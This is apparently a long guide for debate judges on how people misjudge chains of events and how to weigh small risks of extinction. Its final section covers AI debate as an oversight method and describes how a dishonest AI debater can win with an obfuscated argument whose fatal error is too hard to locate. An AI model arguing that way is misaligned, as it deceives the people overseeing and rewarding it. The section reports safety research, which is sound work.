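In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) cite newer experiments against the noise model. In one problem, published by Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo in 2013, a man has a degree in violin performance. One description says that he is an expert mountaineer, which is unlikely, and gives music lessons. Another says that he is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. He is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so averaging and noise both predict more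 errors with the umbrella. People made more errors with the music lessons, which the violin degree supports. An added detail tempts people when the evidence seems to confirm it, even if another detail is more likely to be true.

Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, later compared the noise model with one that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. Both models assume that people use some formal rule of probability, so comparing them can't show whether people do.

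More than one of these explanations could be right. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies. The umbrella result is probably the most useful for a debate judge. Adding a link supported by a good card can make the entire chain more believable, even though it can only make the chain less probable.

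### Inferences in stages, and stories

In most of these problems people judge two events at once, whereas a judge hearing a disadvantage has to account for the uncertainty of each step when judging the next. Charles Gettys and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in the early 1970s under the name multistage inference. They found that people often settle on the most likely answer at one stage and then reason as if it were certain, a pattern the researchers called the best-guess strategy.

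Suppose there is a 70% chance that a foreign government ordered an attack. If it did, war has a probability of 0.8, and if it didn't, 0.1. The correct figure is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Someone using the best-guess strategy decides that the government was responsible and answers 0.8. This mistake grows with each stage and resembles the debate judge's habit of marking a link as won and moving on.

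Jurors also have to reach one decision from a lot of doubtful evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that they do it by building a story from the evidence and then choosing the verdict that fits it best. In an experiment published in 1988, 130 students listened to a recorded summary of the evidence from a murder trial. The researchers kept the evidence the same but arranged each side's part either in the order of the events or witness by witness. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of the students voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did.

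Arrangement alone made that large difference, and a disadvantage already has the better arrangement because it presents events in the order they would happen, from the farm bill to the war. The affirmative's answers usually come as a list: the president has the votes anyway, the rival needs the trade, the generals have a hotline. An affirmative speaker might do better to tell a story in which the trade deal fails and no war follows. The students heard only a summary and didn't deliberate, though, so the effect may be smaller for a judge who takes careful notes on each argument and its answer.

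Explaining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave students the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event, such as a suicide, as if it had happened. Although the students knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards judged it more likely than people who hadn't explained it. The effect depends on how easily the explanation comes. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. Those who read about familiar, concrete symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while people who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to.

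This complicates the advice to retell a chain in one's own words. A judge who tries it may discover a missing step, as John Turner did in the 2015 final. But if the story is easy to tell, retelling it could raise the judge's estimate without adding any evidence. It is safer to retell the chain to look for gaps, and then to tell an equally detailed story in which the chain breaks.

Dividing an event into separate cases also makes it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, from 1994, holds that people judge an event by its description, and give it a higher probability when the description mentions more possibilities. In one study, students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of American deaths. Other students' separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Costello and Watts can also explain this with noise. In their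 model, the estimates for n separate cases add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole event, on average. If the noise rate d were 0.05, judging ten routes to a war separately would add 45 percentage points to the total.

People also underestimate what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with some of the main reasons left out. The share of failures that people attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A negative team that lists ten ways for a war to start may therefore persuade a judge that war is likely, and the judge may barely consider unmentioned ways to avoid it.

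Philip Tetlock found the unpacking effect among specialists. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts thought through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters, were more susceptible to the effect than those who relied on a single big idea. Willingness to consider many possibilities is generally a virtue in a judge, but it also gives a debater more opportunity to persuade that judge with a detailed scenario.

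### What makes a slippery slope persuasive

In *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford asked 60 psychology students to rate how convincing they found short slippery slope arguments against such things as identity cards and legal euthanasia. The researchers varied how likely and how bad the predicted result was. For example, an argument might predict that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead to "medical murder", or only that it would make other patients feel their lives were worth less. The students found arguments more convincing when the predicted result was more likely and when it was worse.

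Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, repeated the experiment three times. In one repetition, with 76 students, arguments with a likely result scored an average of 5.8 out of 10, and those with an unlikely result scored 4.4. Arguments with a very bad result averaged 5.8, and those with a milder one averaged 4.5. In a separate experiment with 80 students, a strong argument against identity cards lowered support for them by 1.25 points on an eleven-point scale, while a weak one lowered it by 0.25.

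People don't treat all slippery slopes alike. They pay attention to probability, but they don't seem to multiply it by the size of the harm. If they did, probability would matter more when the result was worse. Corner found no such pattern when he pooled the four experiments, which had 313 participants. In the only experiment where the two factors interacted reliably, probability mattered less when the result was worse. Making the result likely added about 1.5 points when it was moderately bad and only about 0.7 when it was very bad.

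That experiment used 97 sixth-form students, and Corner suspects that its topics or its younger participants explain the different result. Still, the result fits mini-max reasoning, in which the odds stop mattering once the harm is terrible enough. None of the arguments ended in extinction, so nobody knows how much further the effect would go if they did.

A slippery slope argument is also stronger when its two ends are similar. In an experiment in the 2006 paper, students learned how many species of large animal lived in various places, and which of those places the Finnish government had protected. They then classified a new place with 179 species. When the government had protected a place with 194 species, 11 of 15 students would protect the new one, but none of 15 would when the nearest protected place had 218. Other students rated a slippery slope argument based on the same places, and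 found it more convincing when the numbers were closer (4.0 versus 2.6).

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, confirmed that people find a slippery slope argument more convincing when its first and last cases are similar enough to belong in one category. They think this gives some of these arguments an objective basis, because accepting one case makes people more willing to accept the next. The mechanism applies to a move from one kind of euthanasia to another, but not to a chain from a farm bill to a nuclear war, which don't belong in the same category. A debater who links those two needs causal evidence for every step between them.

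Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue in *The rationality of informal argumentation* that arguments in textbook lists of fallacies can be strong or weak depending on their content. On their view, an argument against a policy is good to the extent that the bad result it predicts is probable and worth avoiding. Corner and colleagues conclude from this that a reasonable person may reject an action because of an unlikely result, if that result is catastrophic enough. This defends the disadvantage as a form of argument, but whether a particular disadvantage is good depends on whether the probability it assigns to the bad result is accurate.

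The philosopher David Enoch objects that people are too bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones to use them safely. Corner replies that the students in these experiments told them apart consistently. But the text often made this easier by stating whether the experts expected the bad result, while a debate judge hears two teams disagree about it.

Some people are more likely than others to believe such arguments. In 15 studies across four countries, Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, found that political conservatives rated slippery slope arguments more highly than liberals did. The first studies used arguments that weren't about politics, such as one in which a single cookie leads to ten the next day and then to a weight gain of fifteen pounds. When 251 Americans rated how likely the chains were to happen, the correlation between conservatism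 and their ratings was 0.16. In three other American samples, which rated how logical the arguments were, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. Holding extreme views in either direction made no reliable difference. Anderson and colleagues attribute the gap to conservatives relying more on intuition. These correlations are weak, so a debater could infer very little from them about any one judge.

### The extra weight of small probabilities

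Even a judge who knows the correct probability may give it too much weight. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky offered 72 people a choice between losing 5 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Both options have the same expected loss, but 83% chose the certain loss, which is roughly what people do when they buy insurance.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to choices like these. For losses, it converts a probability p into a decision weight

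w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

People weigh a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, but a 50% chance as if it were about 45%. This mistake is separate from overestimating the probability. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening, but a good story convinces a judge that the chance is 1%. If the judge then weighs that 1% as 4%, the catastrophe counts forty times as much as it should.

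The probability-weighting curve is based on 25 graduate students' choices between money gambles, in which no outcome had a probability below 1%. If the curve is extended to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it implies that people give that chance about seventy times the weight it should have, but the data don't support that figure. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people treat very small probabilities erratically, either exaggerating or ignoring them.

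Experience can reverse the bias. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared two groups totaling 100 students. One group read descriptions of gambles, and the other learned about them by pressing buttons and watching the results. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from experience, partly because many of them had hardly seen the rare loss. A 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven tries.

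A debate judge learns about nuclear war from descriptions, which should make the judge more likely to give a small risk too much weight. A diplomat who has watched dozens of crises end peacefully may instead treat a small risk as zero.

### What reduces the errors

The best evidence comes from a version of the heart attack problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. They then changed the wording of the questions.

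| Wording | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with a separate estimate of how many are over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with the separate estimate | 360 | 11% |

The two changes together removed about five-sixths of the errors. Picturing a hundred men makes it obvious that the older heart patients are only some of the heart patients. A judge can do the same with a chain by imagining 1,000 worlds in which the farm bill passes, then estimating in how many of them the trade deal fails, and in how many of those the two countries stop talking. Each number can be no larger than the one before it.

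Researchers have long disputed how general the benefit is. Gigerenzer argued that frequencies make several famous biases disappear, and Collins reviews the debate that followed in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman tested the claim together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. When the questions used frequencies, the conjunction fallacy disappeared with some wordings but survived with others. A nuclear war is also harder to imagine as a frequency than a heart attack, because there is no real population of worlds to survey.

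Writing down an estimate for each link seems to help because people multiply badly in their heads. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that with more experience of the separate events, people's estimates of the combination followed the true probabilities more closely but stayed too high. The overestimation shrank when the researchers gave people memory aids showing the separate probabilities. A judge who has thought hard about each link may therefore still misjudge the whole chain without writing the estimates down.

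Training has mixed results. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the error in a transparent version of the Linda problem, compared with 82% of students without that background. When the two statements appeared in a longer list, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them in the wrong order. They knew the rule but didn't notice that it applied. Over four years of real predictions in the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who had about an hour's training in probability had error scores about 6% to 11% lower than untrained forecasters, though that training covered much more than chains of events.

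Small rewards and group discussion also reduce errors. Gary Charness and colleagues reported in 2010 that a small reward for the right answer cut errors on the Linda problem from 58% to 33%. When people could win the reward and discussed the problem in groups of three, only about one group in ten got it wrong. One person who sees the correct answer can often convince the rest of the group, because the answer is easy to demonstrate. Judges on a debate panel, by contrast, usually vote without conferring.

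Asking people about the opposite outcome reduces bias only if they think about it in detail. Charles Lord and colleagues found in 1984 that telling people to be fair did little to reduce their bias, while asking them to consider how they would have reacted to the opposite evidence did much more. Asking for the probability that a war won't happen is not enough, because people's estimates for an event and its opposite usually add up to about 100%, so someone who gives war a 10% chance will usually give peace 90%. The judge has to list ways in which the chain could break, such as a compromise on the trade deal or a phone call from a general. Support theory suggests that listing them will raise the estimate for peace, perhaps too far, but a judge who has heard a detailed case for war and no equally detailed case against it probably needs the correction.

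### Judges who hear both sides

Debate judges may do better than the people in these experiments because they take notes, hear the opposing team point out weak links, and know they must explain their decisions. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common the errors are elsewhere. The 85% error rate is therefore not an estimate of how many debate judges would misjudge an ordinary disadvantage.

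Judges may still misjudge a chain of events after an opponent explains the error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students an argument for each answer to the Linda problem. One explained that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of the students more. But in the dice game, 76% of 88 students picked the correct argument, which explained that one could win on the short sequence and lose on the long one, but never the reverse.

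This suggests that an affirmative speaker can attack a chain by describing particular cases in which the early links happen and the war doesn't, instead of telling the judge that long chains are improbable. But she needs enough speaking time to do this. No laboratory problem has a rule like the debate custom on dropped arguments, under which a judge may treat a weak link as certain if she doesn't answer it.

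Having to give reasons doesn't reliably help either. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves judgement mainly when people expect to explain how they decided and don't know what their audience wants to hear. But debate judges write for debaters and coaches whose customs they know well.

The physicians and the forecasters in Istanbul made the same errors as students, so expertise offers less protection than one might hope. Those forecasters could not compare the two versions of the question, but a debate judge can. Before the debate, the judge can write down the probability of a nuclear war in the next ten years from any cause. If the farm bill chain later seems more likely than that, the judge has either overestimated the chain or set the first figure too low, and both estimates need another look.

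## How to weigh a small chance of extinction against a likely benefit

A judge who has estimated how much a plan adds to the risk of catastrophe still has to decide whether that is too much. Harrison Durland, the critic of far-fetched disadvantages, asks in the Ethos Debate post about the jellyfish plan whether you would accept a 3% chance of human extinction in return for a guaranteed $30 billion. He thinks the trade is a bad one under decision theory, even for three or four times as much money.

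This is why debaters say defence alone can't beat an extinction claim. In the jellyfish debate, the negative might have won Durland's vote if it had admitted that war was unlikely and argued that the plan's benefits weren't worth even a slight increase in the risk.

### Doing the sum

The usual rule is to compare expected values, which requires a common unit. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so $30 billion is worth about 2,300 lives. Extinction would kill some eight billion people and prevent the births of everyone who might have followed. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived a century, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives.

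| Added chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss, counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 million | 300 trillion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |

If only living people count, the $30 billion is worth more than avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk but less than avoiding either of the other risks. The two are worth the same when the risk is about one in 3.5 million. The affirmative won't lower the risk from 3% to that level with a card about diplomacy, because the chain would have to become 100,000 times less likely.

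The result at 0.01% depends on what the money buys. The most effective malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. If they could spend all $30 billion that well, they would save six million people, more than the 800,000 expected deaths from extinction. With future generations included, the extinction risk outweighs the money in every row.

Before using any row, a judge should ask whether the plan could add that much risk. Congress has recently passed about 300 laws in each two-year term. If each law added 0.01% to the chance of extinction, humanity would have about a 30% chance of surviving forty terms of lawmaking. If each added 3%, extinction would be more likely than not after 23 laws. A team that claims such figures for a farm bill has to explain why that bill is so much more dangerous than an ordinary law.

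Expected value distinguishes a 3% risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, as a sensible rule should, but it needs probabilities that people rarely have. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that people make almost all real decisions without exact probabilities, and that those who treat an expert's figure as known have simplified the problem. Very small probabilities are the least reliable. Suppose a judge calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possible mistake adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the judge's figure.

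### A fraction of infinity

Some debaters try to avoid the calculation by quoting Schell (1982). In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell surveys what thousands of nuclear explosions might do to the ozone layer, crops and animals. He admits that human extinction is uncertain and may even be unlikely, because there may be no war, the two sides may hold back some of their weapons, or the natural world may withstand the damage. But extinction would end every human purpose for ever, so he treats the stake as infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concludes that people have no right to risk extinction.

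The debate coach David Cheshier explains in *Is It More Important to Protect Rights or Avert War* (2001) that if a judge treats nuclear war as an infinite loss, any chance of it, however small, is an infinite expected loss. A 1% risk would then be as bad as a 99% risk, though anyone would prefer the 1%. Almost any act would also be forbidden, because putting on either shoe first might carry some minuscule risk of nuclear war.

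The philosopher Alan Hájek found the same flaw in Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to try to believe in God. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value.

Debaters draw a conclusion from Schell that he did not draw himself. He equated a nuclear holocaust that might cause extinction with one that certainly would, and he wanted governments to withdraw the nuclear threat. He was writing about the end of a chain, after thousands of weapons have gone off, and did not address how to treat a farm bill that might start such a chain by distracting a president. He also wrote that even preventing extinction would not justify committing crimes.

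Still, if the stake were infinite, the arithmetic would apply to the farm bill as well. Schell's restraint comes from his ethics, and his mathematical analogy doesn't support it. The simplest fix is to treat the stake as finite. The Earth won't stay habitable forever, so the number of people who will ever live there is enormous but finite, and a 1% risk is again much better than a 99% risk.

Counting future lives as losses rests on a disputed moral view, even when the count is finite. In "The End of the Future" (London Review of Books, 1982), a review of Schell's book, Jeff McMahan imagined that humanity could either stay on Earth or settle a second planet as well. If the second planet would double the number of future people, refusing to settle it would deny life to as many people as extinction would. McMahan doubted that Schell would think the refusal as bad as extinction. A judge who uses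 the right-hand column of the table needs to answer this objection, because future lives account for nearly all of the loss in that column.

### The tyranny of survival

Debaters who argue that rights outweigh a risk of war often quote the philosopher Daniel Callahan's book *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973). Callahan thought that people who treat survival as the supreme value will sacrifice every other value to it. His examples, which Cheshier quotes, include America's internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and Nazi claims about the survival of the Aryan race.

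The internment also shows how fear for survival can weaken scrutiny of the evidence. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for refusing to leave his home. Nearly forty years later a federal court overturned the conviction after finding that the government had withheld evidence contradicting its claims of military necessity.

Callahan wanted people to separate real threats to survival from imaginary ones and to find a balance. Cheshier notes that a team offering a risk of war as one consideration among others is asking for the same balance. Callahan's warning applies better to a team that says any risk of war outweighs any violation of rights, though that team can reply that a nuclear war would destroy rights along with everything else.

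Schell and Callahan agree on a good deal, although teams read them against each other. Schell complained that President Nixon had presented his abuses of power as a small sacrifice for peace, and that Soviet officials had accused their critics of wrecking détente. He feared what governments might feel entitled to do once they claimed to be defending the whole species. A judge can accept that extinction would be uniquely bad and still refuse to excuse a weak link in the argument or a cruel policy on that ground.

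### Avoiding the worst outcome

A judge who distrusts all the probabilities can choose the option whose worst result is least terrible. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong rule of this kind in *The Precautionary Principle* and apply it to genetically modified crops. If people suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, the rule forbids it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

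The rule is most attractive when the possible outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not. *We simply do not know* discusses this kind of uncertainty. The rule is also more attractive when only one choice could end in disaster and avoiding it means giving up little. For example, if physicists suspected that an experiment might destroy the planet, they could decide not to run it.

Legislation is seldom like that. Nobody can be nearly certain that passing a farm bill won't contribute to a war. The same is true of rejecting it, since food shortages can topple governments. If a judge requires near-certainty for both options, the rule forbids both passing and rejecting the bill.

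The economist John Harsanyi objected that the rule fails in everyday life as well. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so under the rule you must take the dull job, however safe flying is. A one-in-a-billion risk of a crash counts as much as a 3% risk.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

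The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in his 1983 book *Risk* that people may treat extremely remote possibilities as impossible, and he warned against a fixation on the worst possible case. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had proposed treating any chance below about one in 10,000 as zero. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and Buffon chose it because men of that age didn't worry about dying that day.

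Regulators also disregard some small risks. *Why De Minimis* (Adler 2007) finds low-probability thresholds throughout American risk regulation. A common threshold is one in a million, but it usually refers to one person's risk of dying. If each of 340 million Americans faces that risk separately, about 340 will die and the country will survive. If humanity as a whole faces a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, but extinction would leave nobody to carry on. Under Buffon's threshold, a judge could ignore an extinction risk with an expected toll of almost 800,000.

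In a later post on Ethos Debate, Durland argues that judges should treat an absurd chain as having a 0.00% chance, while a very unlikely but plausible one might get 0.01% and still count. Durland compares this to driving. Drivers changing lanes don't consider whether they might cause a nuclear war, because their attention is limited and they need it for realistic dangers, such as a car in the blind spot.

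Durland admits that the line is blurry and borrows Justice Potter Stewart's test for obscenity, "I know it when I see it". He also suggests asking whether a reasonable legislator would take the argument seriously. He distrusts any chain that needs three or four sources to connect the plan to the impact.

Those tests would have rejected at least one argument that was right. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that spray cans could damage the ozone layer. The chain went like this:

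1. Spray cans release chlorofluorocarbons.
2. The gases drift up into the stratosphere.
3. Sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
4. The chlorine destroys ozone.
5. More ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

The chemistry behind the warning about spray cans was sound, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, though even Schell, who mentions the cans in passing, found them an incongruous threat. This chain was stronger than its length suggests because every step was a physical process that would continue without anyone making a decision. Checking whether a chain depends on human decisions is a better test than counting sources.

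Any threshold can also fail when several small risks add up. If the negative presents ten independent routes to extinction, each with a probability of one in two million, a judge with a threshold of one in a million would ignore them all, although together they come to five in a million. The threshold should apply to the total risk the plan adds. It should also apply to small chances of preventing a catastrophe, or the judge will favour whichever team argues that its opponents' position is dangerous.

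### Cutting off remote consequences

The debate scholar Irwin Mallin looked to negligence law for a limit that depends less on numbers. A court asks whether someone's carelessness was the proximate cause of a harm, meaning a cause close enough to count. It does not usually hold them responsible for every later event their carelessness helped to cause.

The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a parcel of fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railway and lost. Judge William Andrews thought she should have won, but he agreed that the law has to stop tracing consequences somewhere, and he called the choice of where to stop "practical politics" rather than logic.

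Courts often stop tracing responsibility for a harm at another person's deliberate act, especially one nobody could have foreseen. A debate judge who did the same would stop the farm bill chain where a foreign government breaks off military contacts, or at the latest where a commander orders an attack. This keeps the debate on consequences the students can research, and it reflects the fact that the people who start a war are more responsible for it than the people who subsidise wheat.

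But a court decides who should pay for harm that has already happened, while a policymaker is trying to prevent harm. In July 1914 the leaders of Austria-Hungary knew that attacking Serbia might bring in Russia. Russia's decision was its own, but it would have been absurd for ministers in Vienna to ignore it. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, and a week later Russia, Germany, France and Britain were all at war.

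The conditional probabilities in a well-estimated chain already account for the possibility that each decision-maker will stop. A judge who lowers the chain's probability because of those decisions, and then also disregards everything that follows them, counts the same doubt twice.

### When both choices risk a catastrophe

In a trailer for *Batman v Superman*, Batman reasons that if there is even a 1% chance that Superman is an enemy, people have to treat it as a certainty. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly took the same view of the chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon.

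Durland replies to Batman that Superman might also save humanity, perhaps from an asteroid. Durland adds that Batman has counted the risk of leaving Superman alone but forgotten that trying to destroy him could fail and turn him into the enemy Batman fears.

As with the farm bill, the only risk that matters is the risk the plan adds on balance. Suppose the jellyfish plan adds between one and ten in a million to the risk of extinction by emboldening China, and removes between one and ten in a million by relieving hunger. The net effect could be up to nine in a million in either direction. Counting only people now alive, that is up to 72,000 expected deaths caused or prevented. If the judge has no reason to think one direction more likely than the other, the two possibilities cancel out and the judge can decide the debate on the ordinary benefits.

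The chances that the plan raises or lowers the risk of extinction may not cancel exactly. If the judge thinks there is a 51% chance that the plan adds nine in a million to the risk and a 49% chance that it removes the same amount, the expected loss is about 1,400 living people. The $30 billion, valued at 2,300 lives, still outweighs that. But if the judge counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is 1.8 billion, and the two-point difference between the probabilities is enough to decide against the plan.

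The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two cases. In the first, there is no evidence about remote effects, and it seems fair to let them cancel. In the second, there is serious evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. A judge who has heard cards about Chinese aggression and cards about hunger is in the second case, and calling it 50–50 may be only a guess. In a debate, though, the negative has the burden of proof, so real doubt about the direction of the effect counts against the negative's disadvantage.

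The affirmative can therefore answer an extinction claim without reducing the probability of war to zero. If nobody can think of a specific opposing route, Durland's fallback is to argue that risks this small can't be distinguished from other small risks, so the judge should decide on the more likely results.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, is the problem of what a person should do when the stakes can grow without limit. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger asks how unlikely repayment is and then raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion and the wallet holds ten coins, a promise of more than ten trillion coins makes handing it over the better bet. Pascal eventually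 gives him the wallet.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reply to Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger threatens a vast number of people. Very few people can ever decide the fate of so many others, so the more lives the mugger mentions, the less Pascal should believe that their fate depends on him. If the probability falls as fast as the number grows, the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. A judge can be similarly suspicious of a debater who responds to doubts about her link by raising her impact from a war to extinction.

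Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than any sure benefit, provided the prize is large enough. Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though it sounds crazy. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a deathbed bargain. You have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. The trade seems good, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

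There are three ways to respond, and each has a cost:

- You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless.
- You can refuse at some point, which they call timid. You then turn down a prize ten times as large to avoid making it 0.1% less likely, and on a timid view there must be cases where no prize, however large, would make up for such a small change.
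- You can say that every trade was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first. You then deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

This is the strongest argument for fanaticism, because each trade looks reasonable on its own. Hayden Wilkinson added another in 2022, arguing that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient India.

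The strongest argument against fanaticism also uses a gamble. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins two years of happy life if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but every prize the player could win is finite. Someone who maximises expected years would therefore give up any prize, after winning it, for another turn. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2021 that preferences like these violate a natural extension of the rule that if you would prefer one option however things turned out, you should prefer it now. Fanaticism is appealing because it looks more consistent than the alternatives, so this inconsistency is a serious problem for it.

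Debate judges seldom need to settle this dispute. People on both sides of it could agree that it is very important to avoid a real 0.01% increase in the chance of extinction. They would disagree about a risk of one in a trillion, which is still an expected loss of 10,000 lives if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. But the negative would then need evidence about an equally tiny effect, and no card could show that a farm bill raises the risk of extinction by one in a trillion rather than lowering it by that much.

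## Long chains in debates between AI systems

AI companies train their systems partly by having people rate the answers. That stops working when an answer is too long or difficult for the rater to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate to solve this problem. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker AI picks the winner, and the winner receives the reward in training. The method works only if telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. In that case, the systems would learn to argue honestly because doing so wins debates.

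The judge never has to follow the whole argument, because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI has written a large change to a company's software. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function line by line. The opponent picks a line that calls a software library and says the library doesn't behave that way. The first AI cites the documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

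Many of the same researchers have worked out how little a judge needs to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to a faulty step. The judge reads the step's number, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with a million steps, that is 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and 3 to check it. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so will always find a faulty step if there is one.

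### A chain with no false step

This method works when a wrong conclusion needs at least one wrong step. A chain of forecasts can go wrong without one. Suppose an AI debater argues that a policy will end in catastrophe and gives twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the ones before. By the chain rule, the whole chain has a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The opposing AI correctly rates this catastrophe as unlikely but can't name a bad step, because all twenty are good forecasts. If it challenges step 14, the judge will still find that step likely. A judge who then rules for the first AI has accepted a conclusion that is 88% likely to be false.

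This is an inference from how the judge checks the argument, and none of the experiments described below has tested it. It also depends on what the debaters have to write down. If they must give a probability for each step and a running total, the argument does contain a false step. The total falls below one half at the seventh step (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), so a debater who still concludes that "the catastrophe is likely" has made an arithmetic mistake that the opponent can point to.

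Long chains cause trouble when the debaters argue in ordinary prose, because each step is treated as either right or wrong and nothing in the argument records the doubt that has built up. Policy debate judges also overlook this doubt when they mark each link as simply won.

At least one of the twenty steps will probably fail, but nobody can say which. Researchers had already encountered arguments with this structure.

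### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of the 2018 proposal in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Debaters arguing for wrong answers found several ways to cheat, such as using an ambiguous word and deciding what it meant later, depending on what the opponent said. Cross-examination could stop that by forcing the debater to commit to a meaning.

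Researchers found no remedy for another tactic, which they called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater might be sure that the conclusion was wrong and still be unable to show where the argument failed. To the judge, this looks just like a sound argument that the opponent can't rebut.

Prime numbers give a clear example. Computers can quickly test whether a very large number is prime, but no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater says that it is prime. The debater splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent has run the test and knows that a factor exists, but has to guess which range it is in. The dishonest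 debater then splits that range into ten, and the opponent has to guess again. After six rounds, an opponent who is looking for one particular factor has about one chance in a million of having guessed right every time.

A long chain of forecasts can put the opponent in the same position even if nobody is dishonest. The difficulty also has a different source, because enough computation would find the factor but probably wouldn't reveal whether a particular general will hold his fire next spring.

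### Giving each step a probability

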